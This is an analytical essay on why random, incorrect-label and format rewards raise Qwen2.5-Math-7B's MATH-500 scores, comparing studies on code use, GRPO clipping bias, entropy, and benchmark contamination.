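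Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. The invented outputs are often right. When they changed 999 to 1000, the model wrote much the same function and gave the correct answer, 4344. On a problem about the distance between two points, it gave √117 correctly to fourteen decimal places. For comparison, Interconnects reports that OpenAI's o3 managed about eight decimal places without code, while a larger OLMo model went wrong at the fourth.

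Whether the model writes code depends on how the question is worded. Shao and colleagues rephrased the base-six problem as one about having 999 objects and writing that number using only the digits 0 to 5. The model still treated it as a base-six problem but solved it in prose, without Python, and this time got it right. They conclude that the model uses code when a question resembles training examples that had code in their solutions. Lambert suspects that the training data included benchmark questions with the numbers changed. Alibaba hasn't published the data, so neither idea can be checked directly.

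Before any reinforcement learning, 65.0% of the model's answers on MATH-500 contained Python, and 60.9% of those were correct. The first version of the paper gives the accuracy of answers in prose alone as 28.0%, 29% and 35.0% in different places. Only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4% exactly, since 198 correct answers out of 325 with code and 49 out of 175 without add up to 247 out of 500.

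The share of answers with code rose gradually to as much as 95.6% under random reward, and jumped to around 90% within about 15 steps under the other rewards. Accuracy rose at the same time. This is consistent with training making an existing, useful habit more frequent, but the simultaneous rise is weak evidence by itself.

Shao and colleagues therefore sorted the 500 problems by whether the model used code before training and whether it used code after 150 steps, then counted the net gain in correct answers in each group. Averaged over the five rewards, 58.3% of the net gain came from problems on which the model had switched from prose to code.

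That average conceals a wide range. The counts and percentages that Shao and colleagues print for each reward are enough to work out the separate shares:

| Reward | Answers with code after 150 steps | Share of net gain from prose-to-code switches |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 47% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 72% | 50% |
| Incorrect label | 86% | 59% |
| Format | 93% | 75% |
| Random | 82% | 82% |

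For random reward, the switch to code accounts for 64 of the 78 additional correct answers. On the 268 problems where the model used code both before and after training, it did slightly worse, answering 155 correctly, down from 164. So coin-flip training made the model write code more often without making its code more accurate. This is the best evidence in the paper for amplification, and the average of 58.3% understates it.

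Unlike coin-flip training, ground-truth training made the model more accurate in prose than in code, although prose had started out worse. Code use rose sharply at first, then fell below its starting level by step 150, while accuracy reached 78.2%. By then the model was right on 82% of its prose answers and 74% of its code answers. A reward that tracks correctness can therefore keep improving the model after the easy switch to code.

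*Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that ground-truth reward made the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B write code less often on logic puzzles, while format and random rewards had no significant effect on how often it did.

### Forcing code and withholding reward from it

The switching analysis doesn't prove that using code improved the model's answers. The model may choose code for problems it would have solved anyway, or some other change may have improved its answers while code use happened to rise. Shao and colleagues therefore intervened on code use directly.

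First, without changing the parameters, they forced every response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." If code helps Qwen2.5-Math, its score should rise immediately. The table shows the result for eight models and how each used code before the intervention.

| Model | Answers with code | Correct with code | Correct without code | Change when forced to use Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
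| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | – | 3.0% | +10.0 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | – | 9.0% | −1.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | −21.6 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | −28.6 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt asking for code raised Qwen2.5-Math's score by 15.0 points without any training, about 70% of its gain from 300 steps of training on random rewards. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. This fits the idea that code helps only models that already use it well.

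However, the forced opening changes how a model uses code as well as how often, and some of the +15.0 may have come from the first change. Qwen2.5-7B already used code in 92.2% of its answers, so moving the rest into code could have lowered its score by five points at most, but its score fell by 19.4. The forced opening must also have made its code answers worse, perhaps because it commits the model to code before any reasoning about the problem.

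The figures for OLMo2-7B-SFT, a supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo 2, should also be read with caution. The model wrote code in 98% of its answers, so its 40% accuracy without code is based on only ten answers, four of them correct.

Next they trained with a reward of 1 for any response that contained the word "python" and 0 otherwise. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing code in more than 99% of its answers, and the Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the forced opening. Other models improved little. The reward did not depend on whether an answer was right, so this result directly shows that making one habit more frequent can raise this model's score.

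The third intervention went the other way. Shao and colleagues combined an existing reward with a ban on code, so that a response earned 1 only if it met the original condition and did not contain the word "python". If code were the whole explanation, spurious rewards should stop working. The results were mixed:

- With the format reward, the gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B disappeared.
- With the incorrect-label reward, the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before. On the harder competition tests it was smaller but still present.
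- With ground truth, the model still improved.

The format result supports the code explanation, but the incorrect-label result contradicts its strong form, because the model gained just as much on MATH-500 while training made it use code less. The ban on code also helped two models that tend to use code even though it hurts their accuracy. One of them, OLMo2-7B-SFT, got worse under the plain format and incorrect-label rewards but gained 8.9 and 5.5 points with the ban added.

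These runs provide little evidence about coin-flip rewards in particular. Any reward that suppresses code must depend on whether the response contains code, so a coin-flip reward with a ban on code would no longer be random.

### How much of the gain code can explain

If training had made the model use code in every answer without changing the accuracy of its code answers, it would have scored about 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. Random reward raised its score to 70.8%, so more frequent code alone can explain at most about half of the gain.

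The limit is approximate, because the problems the model first answered in prose may suit code better than average. The forced opening gave 64.4%, slightly above the limit but still six points below the random-reward run.

The model also improved on problems it answered without code after training. Of 90 such problems, it got 49 right before training and 72 right after 150 steps of random reward. Increased use of code can't explain this improvement.

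Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math tends to repeat itself more than Llama or OLMo do, and that its answers with code often avoid this. They trained models with a reward that was 0 if any string appeared more than ten times in a response and 1 otherwise. The two Qwen2.5-Math models improved on MATH-500 and on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, while other models improved very little or got worse. Part of the benefit of code may therefore be that it keeps the model from repeating itself, which a model could also learn to avoid in prose.

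Formatting is another possible explanation. With the default prompt, only 78.9% of the untrained model's responses contained an answer the grader could read. If the unreadable responses had been right as often as the readable ones, fixing the format alone would have raised the score to about 63%. This assumption is optimistic because a response that never reaches a boxed answer has often gone wrong earlier. Shao and colleagues doubt that format explains much because, when they compared several prompts, the one with the most readable answers did not give the highest accuracy.

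The low starting score is somewhat suspect for the same reason. Even an irrelevant prompt could raise it considerably, and Chandak, Goel and Prabhu included this paper among those whose reported baselines they compared with official or standardised evaluations. A model that starts below its real ability has more room to improve under any reward.

Spurious rewards can also help without code in other models. In the logic-puzzle experiments of *Mirage or Method?*, they improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two groups of puzzles, although it almost never wrote code before or after training. Shao and colleagues present code as a case study of one behaviour that training can bring out, and do not claim that it is the full explanation. That seems right to me on their evidence. Code is the largest identified part of the random-reward gain, and less repetition and better formatting could plausibly explain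 the rest.

Each of these runs took about a day on eight GPUs. Shao and colleagues suggest that RLVR brings out existing abilities without teaching new ones, but they limit this suggestion to training at roughly the scale of open research. In Interconnects, Lambert argues that the leading laboratories use far more computation and that training at that scale can teach new behaviour.

### Why rewards for wrong answers help

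The incorrect-label reward is easier to explain than a coin flip because it distinguishes between responses, though it seems more perverse because it rewards the model only for being wrong. Shao and colleagues offer two explanations in the paper and a third in their slides.

The wrong labels came from the model's own majority votes, so they are answers that reasonable working can produce. Suppose the label for the base-six problem were 4323. A response would earn the reward only by reaching that number, most likely by using the right method and getting one digit wrong. Training would then reinforce both the method and the error. The method would still be useful on the next problem, where the same error probably would not recur.

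The reward also works partly as a format reward. A response earns it only by matching a label, which requires finishing and stating an answer that the grader can extract.

Finally, a few of the labels treated as wrong may be correct. The program that extracts and compares answers makes mistakes, and it marked some variants of the correct answer as incorrect. For those problems, the model received rewards close to ground truth.

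Shao and colleagues did not test these reasons separately, but the runs that banned code provide weak evidence. Under the ban, the format reward stopped working but the incorrect-label reward still worked. If incorrect labels helped only by enforcing a format, both should have failed. This favours the first or third reason, though the two runs used different training problems.

None of this applies to random reward, which favours neither sound methods nor readable answers. The fact that most responses contain code doesn't help explain its effect either. Shao and colleagues note in their slides that the objection to counting correct answers rewarded by chance also applies to code answers rewarded by chance.

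The case for amplification is incomplete because coin-flip rewards give the model no reason to write code more often, even though the extra code explains much of the rise in its score. Shao and colleagues attribute the increase in code to GRPO's clipping, which they believe favours whatever the model already tends to do, and they found no reliable gain when they removed it. In 2025 they called this a conjecture and left the exact mechanism to future work, but in the ICML version they present it as the explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares the clipping explanation with two others, memorised test questions and the model's general strength, and considers the question open because the studies behind them used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

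## The same random rewards under different training algorithms

GRPO's clipping is the main suspected cause of the extra code that Qwen2.5-Math wrote after training with coin-flip rewards. Clipping is easy to switch off, so several groups have trained with the same random rewards with and without it, and they got different results.

### What clipping does to a token

GRPO collects many responses at once and then uses them over several updates. In the runs of Shao and colleagues, each step had eight updates, each on a different 128 responses. The policy that generated the responses, π_old, matches the current policy only at the first update. By the eighth, seven updates have already shifted the token probabilities in the responses not yet used, because the same parameters determine the probabilities in every response.

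The algorithm keeps track of this shift with a ratio for every token,

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

A ratio of 1.1 means that the token is now 10% more likely than when the model wrote it. For each token, training tries to raise the quantity

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big),$$

where A is the response's advantage and "clip" replaces a ratio outside the permitted range with the nearest end of the range. With the usual ε of 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

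If the advantage A is positive and the ratio has passed 1.2, the quantity stays at 1.2A however much more the token's probability rises, so its slope is zero and the token gets no further upward push. Likewise, a token with a negative advantage gets no further downward push once the ratio has dropped below 0.8. Clipping never reduces a push back towards the old probability.

A token that starts at probability 0.5 can therefore rise to 0.6 before its own updates stop pushing it up, while one that starts at 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit has no effect. Updates to other tokens can still carry a token past its limits.

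Clipping is meant to keep the policy close to the one that wrote the responses. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this with ordinary rewards, training a small Qwen model on school maths problems using responses from earlier versions of the model. REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, collapsed without clipping. With clipping, training worked about equally well whether or not the algorithm also weighted each token by its importance-sampling ratio. Experiments that switch clipping off are therefore harder to interpret, because they remove a stabiliser along with any bias from clipping.

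### Why the average push is no longer zero

Shao and colleagues' argument starts from the tokens that have crossed a limit. Inside the limits, random rewards and penalties cancel on average, as before. Above the upper limit the algorithm drops the positive advantages but keeps the negative ones, so the average push is downwards. Below the lower limit it drops the negative ones, and the average push is upwards. Shao and colleagues write the expected gradient as

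$$\mu\;\mathbb{E}\begin{cases} +\nabla_\theta \rho_t & \text{if } \rho_t < 1-\varepsilon \\ \;\;\,0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho_t \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -\nabla_\theta \rho_t & \text{if } \rho_t > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

where μ is the average of the advantage with negative values counted as zero. For fair coins and groups of 16, it is about 0.48.

This pulls the model back towards the old policy from either side, but Shao and colleagues argue that it favours common tokens over rare ones because of where the limits fall. A token with an old probability of 0.85 never receives the downward push, because its upper limit is above 1. A token that starts at 0.02 receives it as soon as its probability passes 0.024. This makes it hard for rare tokens to gain probability, which collects on what the model already tends to do.

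For example, suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.85 and 0.15, and the first few updates in a step move the log-odds between them by 0.25, with either direction equally likely. If the move favours the rarer token, its probability rises to 0.185, which is 1.23 times its old value and past the limit. If the move goes against it, its probability falls to 0.121, which is 0.81 times its old value and still within the limit. Later updates in the same step tend to undo the rise but not the fall, so the rarer token loses probability on average, even though the random rewards favour neither token. There is no such effect when both tokens start at 0.5, because a move in either direction then has the same effect on the token it favours.

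The idea predates the random-reward experiments. In Interconnects, Lambert traces it to DAPO, a variant of GRPO whose developers had seen entropy collapse early in ordinary training. They thought the upper clipping limit restrained increases in the probability of unlikely tokens while letting likely ones grow freely, so they raised the limit.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the effect of each limit separately. They analysed a simplified model with its own adjustable score for every token in every context. Under random rewards, the part of the entropy change that is proportional to the learning rate vanishes except for two clipping terms. In one version of their analysis, and leaving out constants, the change is

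$$\Delta H \;\propto\; p_{\text{low}}\,(S_{\text{low}} - H)\;-\;p_{\text{high}}\,(S_{\text{high}} - H).$$

Here p_low and p_high are the probabilities that a sampled token lies beyond the lower and upper limits, respectively. S_low and S_high are the average surprisal (negative log probability) of those tokens, and H is the entropy, the average surprisal of all tokens. If the tokens beyond the limits are rarer than average, both brackets are positive, so the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit lowers it.

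The two effects oppose each other, so the net direction depends on which limit matters more. Setting both limits to 0.2 does not make them quite symmetrical, because on a logarithmic scale the upper limit is 0.18 away and the lower one 0.22. A rare token therefore reaches the upper limit sooner. Park and colleagues note that the result does not hold for every policy. It depends on the fact that pretrained language models put most of their probability on a few tokens at each position. They report that random rewards lowered entropy across a broad set of model families, so on their account the effect isn't peculiar to Qwen.

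### Training without clipping

If clipping explains the gains, they should disappear without it. Shao and colleagues removed it in three ways. First, they deleted clipping from the calculation and kept everything else, including the eight updates per step. Second, they used all 1,024 responses in a single update. Third, they cut the number of prompts per step from 64 to 8, so the model wrote only 128 responses, enough for one update. With only one update per step, the current policy always equals π_old, so every ratio is 1 and clipping never occurs.

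In the main comparison, which ran for about 650 steps, only the model trained with clipping wrote code more often and gained about 21 points. The average probability of the tokens in its responses also rose, but it stayed roughly constant for the model trained without clipping. Across several seeds, models trained with clipping improved consistently, while those trained without it did not meaningfully improve on average.

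The methods differed in ways the average doesn't show. When Shao and colleagues deleted the clipping, results varied widely between seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy. With one update per step, all runs stayed within a fairly narrow band. Shao and colleagues note that these steadier runs made only an eighth as many updates, so 650 of their steps contain as many updates as about 81 standard steps. In the version with the larger batch, each update also averages the random rewards from eight times as many responses. Both changes remove clipping, but they also shrink the random walk, so we would expect a flat curve even if clipping had no effect.

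The runs with clipping deleted are therefore the fairer test. They suggest that clipping makes the gains reliable but isn't required for a gain, since some seeds did well without it.

Shao and colleagues' run that rewarded one response in a thousand gives some reason to doubt that clipping is the whole explanation. Clipping has an effect only if one update in a step changes some tokens' probabilities and a later update in the same step finds them past a limit. In that run, nearly three quarters of steps contained at most one rewarded response, so at most one group of 16 had any non-zero advantages. Clipping therefore had little opportunity to act, yet accuracy still rose substantially. This evidence isn't decisive, because the 16 responses may have been spread over several updates, and practical optimisers keep changing a model for a while after the last non-zero gradient.

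### Algorithms that follow the gradient more closely

Oertell and colleagues varied the whole algorithm, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four methods. They regard two of these as faithful to the true policy gradient.

RLOO (REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline) compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt and applies the plain policy gradient. REBEL takes pairs of responses and adjusts the model so that the change in their relative log-probability matches the difference between their rewards. When the rewards are coin flips, that difference is 1, 0 or −1 and averages zero, so the best fit over many pairs leaves the model unchanged. The other two methods were GRPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipping. PPO learns its baseline with a separate model instead of computing it from a group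 of responses.

Under random reward, accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL. Both algorithms improved it with ground-truth reward, so they could learn in this set-up. PPO and GRPO could change accuracy considerably in either direction under random reward. For example, GRPO raised accuracy with one seed and lowered it with another.

Oertell and colleagues attribute the difference to "heuristics like clipping or normalization". The effects of these two can be partly separated. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that, before clipping, the RLOO and GRPO gradients for a prompt have the same direction and differ only in size. If a fraction q of the responses earns a reward, RLOO scales the gradient by q(1 − q) and GRPO by √(q(1 − q)). When half the coins land heads, these factors are 0.25 and 0.5, so normalisation roughly doubles the size of each random update without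 favouring any direction. This could make GRPO runs drift further from their starting point than RLOO runs, though practical optimisers rescale gradients and cancel much of the difference.

The effect of reusing old responses is harder to separate from that of clipping, because clipping is used to keep training stable when responses are reused. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes RLOO as an unbiased method that always trains on fresh responses, and GRPO as one that trains on stale responses and clips for stability. The paper reports that replacing GRPO with RLOO greatly improved an agent trained on informative rewards, possibly because RLOO let the agent move further from its starting point for the same number of samples. RLOO therefore does not keep performance flat under every reward.

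Oertell and colleagues' cleanest experiment used a two-armed bandit instead of a language model. In a two-armed bandit, a learner repeatedly chooses between two options and receives a payoff. They made both options equally good on average and started the learner with a preference for one of them. The learner tended to drift towards that option when trained with GRPO, but not with REINFORCE.

The problem is too simple for memorised answers, prompts or Python to explain the drift. Curvature can't easily explain it either. Equal moves up and down in log-odds lower the average probability of the likelier option, as in the earlier example of a response at 0.90, but GRPO raised it. The drift matches the two-token calculation above. This is good evidence that GRPO has a built-in bias towards what is already likely, and it supports the central part of Shao and colleagues' argument.

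It doesn't show that the preference raises maths scores. GRPO with clipping lowered the language model's accuracy with one of the seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the consistent gains that Shao and colleagues saw.

### Can so little clipping matter?

In December 2025, Chen and colleagues challenged the clipping explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems as Shao and colleagues, with the same learning rate, batch size and clipping limit, and repeated the run several times with and without clipping. Performance often improved without clipping and could decline with it, nearly the reverse of what Shao and colleagues had found.

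They also measured how often clipping was active. It affected about 0.1% of tokens on average, or about four tokens in a 4,096-token response, and never more than 0.2%. The rate is below 1% in most GRPO training, but it was unusually low for this model.

Chen and colleagues found that tighter clipping did not increase the gains in successful runs, although it should have if clipping drove them. They tried limits of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs each. Some runs failed to improve, as with the limit of 0.2, and the successful ones ended at about 70% whatever the limit. Among these, tighter clipping mainly reduced the differences between seeds.

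Their theoretical argument compares the raw objective for each response, which is the sum of ratio times advantage over all tokens, with the amount that upper clipping removes from it. They assume that every token has a probability of at least one in a million and otherwise use the settings of their experiments. On average, the raw objective is then at least 17.15 times as large in absolute value as the amount removed. (The figure is about 16.6 if the largest advantage is set to √15 instead of their slightly low 3.75.) They conclude that clipping cannot supply a meaningful learning signal.

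Comparing absolute sizes doesn't support the conclusion, because it ignores direction. Over many updates, most of the raw part cancels out, but a bias that always points the same way accumulates.

Suppose each update has a random part of size 17 and a constant part of size 1. After n updates, the random part has typically grown to 17√n and the constant part to n. They are equal after 289 updates, or about 36 steps at eight updates per step. After 300 steps, or 2,400 updates, the constant part is nearly three times as large as the random part. If the random part of each update were instead 1,000 times as large as the constant part, the total random part would still be about 20 times as large after 300 steps.

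Chen and colleagues' bound doesn't settle whether clipping matters. It is a lower bound on the ratio, so the true value could be anywhere above it. It also applies to the value of the objective, while the model moves along the gradient. Clipping a token just past its limit barely changes the token's value but removes all of its gradient. The random part is also spread over every direction in which the model can change. If the bias is concentrated in a few of those directions, such as the choice between likely and unlikely tokens, it is much larger relative to the noise there than the total suggests.

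### Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it

In Chen and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Clipping affected only about one token in a thousand, but that was enough to change whether the model's behaviour became more or less varied. A small bias can evidently outweigh the noise, at least in its effect on entropy.

The rise without clipping comes from the curvature effect described earlier, which Chen and colleagues work out for entropy. For one update with step size η and groups of G responses, the expected change in entropy is approximately

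$$-\,\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\;\Phi(\pi_{\text{old}})\;\eta^2,$$

where Φ depends on how lopsided the policy is. For a choice between two options with probabilities β and 1 − β,

$$\Phi = 1 + (1-2\beta)\,\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

This is positive when the more likely option has a probability below 0.824 and negative when its probability is above that. Expected entropy therefore falls if the two options start with fairly similar probabilities and rises if one starts out much more likely than the other.

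At an even split, entropy is at its maximum of 0.69, so a move in either direction lowers it. At a probability of 0.90, entropy is 0.33. Raising the log-odds by 1 lowers it to 0.17, and lowering them by 1 raises it to 0.54. The average of these is 0.35, slightly higher than at the start, because entropy has more room to rise than to fall when the model is nearly certain.

Chen and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each of 500 training problems and estimated Φ for each problem to see which side of the threshold the real model was on. Φ was negative for 358 problems, which fits the rise in entropy they saw without clipping.

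With clipping, their theorem adds a term that depends on how often responses with positive advantages pass the upper limit, and by how much. This term can turn the expected rise into a fall. The clipping effect in Park and colleagues' analysis is proportional to η, while the curvature effect is proportional to η². This difference doesn't determine which effect is larger for small steps, because smaller steps also take fewer tokens past the limits.

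So clipping makes the model more predictable, as Shao and colleagues proposed, but not necessarily more accurate. Accuracy improved in some runs where entropy fell and in some where it rose. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model on harder competition problems with clipping, entropy fell but accuracy fluctuated without improving much. Without clipping, entropy rose on those problems, and accuracy improved in some runs and fell in others. A model that gives its most likely answers more often scores higher only if those answers tend to be right, and Chen and colleagues argue that this depends on how strong the model is to begin with.

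They also removed clipping from the training of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that had learned to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. Under random rewards, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but at around step 150 the gradients became enormous and performance collapsed. The rise is further evidence that a gain doesn't require clipping, although it comes from a single run. The collapse illustrates clipping's other role, which is to keep training stable, because the same model also improved with clipping on and had no comparable failure. This protection matters more when responses are long and gradients are large, so it is less important for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has a short context.

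### Different set-ups, different verdicts

All three studies trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, but not in the same way.

| | Shao and colleagues | Oertell and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | DeepScaleR | MATH | DeepScaleR |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 | 128 |
| Accuracy with clipping | rose consistently | rose or fell, depending on the seed | rose in some runs, fell in others |
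| Accuracy without clipping | no average gain, but some seeds rose | flat (RLOO and REBEL) | often rose |

Chen and colleagues compiled most of these differences and concluded that the results are not directly comparable. Oertell and colleagues also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, a quarter of the model's context, which makes the score sensitive to length because longer answers get no credit. Their learning rate was a fifth of the others', so fewer tokens' probabilities should have changed enough for clipping to affect them. That may be why scores in their GRPO runs did not consistently rise or fall, though the lower learning rate makes the considerable size of the changes more surprising.

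The disagreement between Shao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues is harder to explain, since their settings were nearly the same. Chen and colleagues point to the prompt, saying that theirs told the model to put its final answer in a box and that Shao and colleagues' did not. But the first version of Shao and colleagues' paper reports using Qwen's official prompt, which contains that instruction. The prompts may have differed in some other way, and a small difference could have a large effect. In Shao and colleagues' tests, the untrained model's score ranged from 49.4% to 68.8% when only the prompt changed.

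Chance is the other possible explanation for the conflicting results on clipping. Suppose one setting improved five of six runs and another improved three of six. If the settings were equally good, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still arise about 27% of the time. With only a few seeds per setting, two careful groups could easily reach opposite conclusions.

Despite their different conclusions, all three studies accept that random rewards have no average effect through the plain gradient, and all three found that single runs can still move a long way. Each also has evidence that clipped training favours what is already likely: higher token probabilities in Shao and colleagues' runs, the drift in Oertell and colleagues' bandit, and falling entropy in Chen and colleagues' runs. They disagree about whether this preference raises the scores.

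Clipping probably contributes to the rise in code use that Shao and colleagues saw, because code was already the model's most common way of answering. It is unlikely to be the whole cause, since there were also gains without it. Park and colleagues' analysis suggests that keeping only one of the two clipping limits would be a sharper test than switching clipping off. If the gains come from the model concentrating on behaviour that was already likely, random rewards should raise accuracy more reliably with only the upper limit than with only the lower one.

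## A clean arithmetic test for memorised answers

Clipping can push a policy towards what it already tends to produce, but this does not show which existing behaviour raised Qwen2.5-Math's score on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues point to its tendency to write Python. The model may also have memorised answers. The problems and solutions had been public for years when Alibaba released the model, so its pretraining data may have included them, which researchers call contamination. Random rewards might then have made the model more likely to recall those answers, and the gain would not carry over to new problems.

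In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility by looking for traces of the test problems in the model and by repeating the random-reward training on arithmetic problems they had generated themselves.

### Completing problems from their opening words

Wu and colleagues cut each problem off partway and had the model continue the text by always choosing the most probable token. A model that has never seen the problem should usually produce a different ending. In one example, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The original problem is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Qwen completed it word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B continued the same opening with a question about divisors.

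The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60% of the text.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench appeared after the Qwen2.5 models, and none of the three models completed any problem from either. A model can guess some endings when it sees more of the problem. Given the first 80%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and Llama completed three. But given only the first 40%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 39.2% of MATH-500 problems, which guessing can't explain.

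Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the correct final answer. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. Llama3.1-8B is a weak baseline, though, because in this setting it answered only 1.6% of the complete problems correctly. The instruction-tuned Llama is a fairer comparison. It answered 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the shortened ones correctly, keeping about a third of its accuracy, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got four of the 30 answers right whether it saw the whole problem or only 40% of it.

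This is strong evidence that the model's training data included many of these problems together with their solutions. It is weaker evidence about what random rewards do, because the model had already memorised them before reinforcement learning and still scored only about 50% on MATH-500.

Wu and colleagues found that much of this low score comes from the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The untrained model scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it. The higher score is slightly above the 70.8% that Shao and colleagues reached after 300 steps of random rewards, but below the 78.5% they reached with ground-truth rewards. So random rewards may largely have taught the model to handle a template that was not in its pretraining data.

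Wu and colleagues take the convergence on the template-free score as a sign of recall, but the template seems to suppress general problem-solving as well as memory. It does suppress recall. With the template, the model answered only 20.2% of the problems shortened to 60% of their length. But removing it also helped on newer problems. Averaged over 16 attempts, accuracy rose from 5.8% to 9.5% on LiveMathBench and from 3.5% to 6.9% on AIME 2025. Both sets are small, but these gains are proportionally larger than the one on MATH-500, where accuracy rose from 48.8% to 68.5%.

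### Random rewards on newly generated arithmetic

For problems that the model could not have memorised, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions. It starts from whole numbers between 0 and 100, along with fractions, squares and cubes made from them, and combines these using between 1 and 20 additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. The resulting set, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems of each length. One five-step problem asks for the value of

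$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2,$$

which is 8586.00036544592.

A reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise would almost always be 0 here, because the model would have to get every decimal place right. Wu and colleagues therefore used a graded reward for correctness,

$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\min(|a-b|,\,1) - \tfrac{1}{2}\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

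where a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, an answer of 8586 earns 0.9998, 8587 earns about 0.50, 9000 earns 0.48 and 0 earns nothing. The average reward is therefore not the percentage of problems solved, since a rough estimate can earn nearly half marks.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the five-step and ten-step problems, using 700 for training and 300 for testing. With the correct reward, performance rose steadily and surpassed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable. The model either stayed near its starting level or made small, unreliable gains, which they attribute to learning the answer format. These gains faded when the problems went from five steps to ten.

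An inverted reward, which is high when the correct reward is low, quickly destroyed performance. This is unsurprising because it penalises accurate answers. It also differs from the incorrect-label reward that helped on MATH-500. The random-reward runs are therefore the better test of contamination.

Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also improved only with the correct reward, but it never reached its own best-of-16 level. Spurious rewards left it below its starting point. Wu and colleagues conclude that Qwen is better at mathematics, but that this does not explain its gain from random rewards. If it did, they argue, the gain should also have appeared on clean problems.

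### How random rewards might bring out stored answers

Wu and colleagues base their explanation on Shao and colleagues' argument that clipping favours tokens that already have high probabilities. In a sample of 100 MATH-500 problems, the digits of the final answers mostly had high probabilities even before training. They argue that once the model has learned the expected answer format, it produces the memorised answers and its score jumps. In ten-step arithmetic, the probabilities were more spread out, typically around 0.5, and the random updates mostly cancel out.

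This explanation assumes that clipping matters, which is disputed. Wu and colleagues also describe the answer format as improbable at first, but a bias towards probable tokens should make an improbable format rarer. This problem may be small in practice, since most of the untrained model's responses already had a readable answer. The explanation also gives no reason for training to favour memory over code, because it applies to any probable tokens, including those in the first line of a Python function.

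As further evidence, they used ROUGE-L to measure how much the model's responses before and after training overlapped. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and a score of 1 means the texts are identical.

| Problems | Correct reward | Random reward | Incorrect-label reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.555 | 0.601 | 0.563 |
| Arithmetic, 5 steps | 0.225 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
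| Arithmetic, 10 steps | 0.193 | 0.251 | 0.279 |

On both MATH-500 and the arithmetic problems, spurious rewards left the responses closer to the originals than the correct reward did. Wu and colleagues see the MATH-500 result as a sign that spurious rewards trigger recall while the correct reward leads the model to new reasoning. But there is nothing to recall on the arithmetic problems, so a simpler explanation is that spurious rewards change the model less. The high overlap on MATH-500 as a whole fits memorisation better, although long strings of digits may vary more between attempts than ordinary worked solutions do.

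### Skills that arithmetic does not use

The results on RandomCalculation are good evidence against the claim that random rewards improve a capable model at every mathematical task. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that random rewards amplify a particular skill, because the problems may not need that skill.

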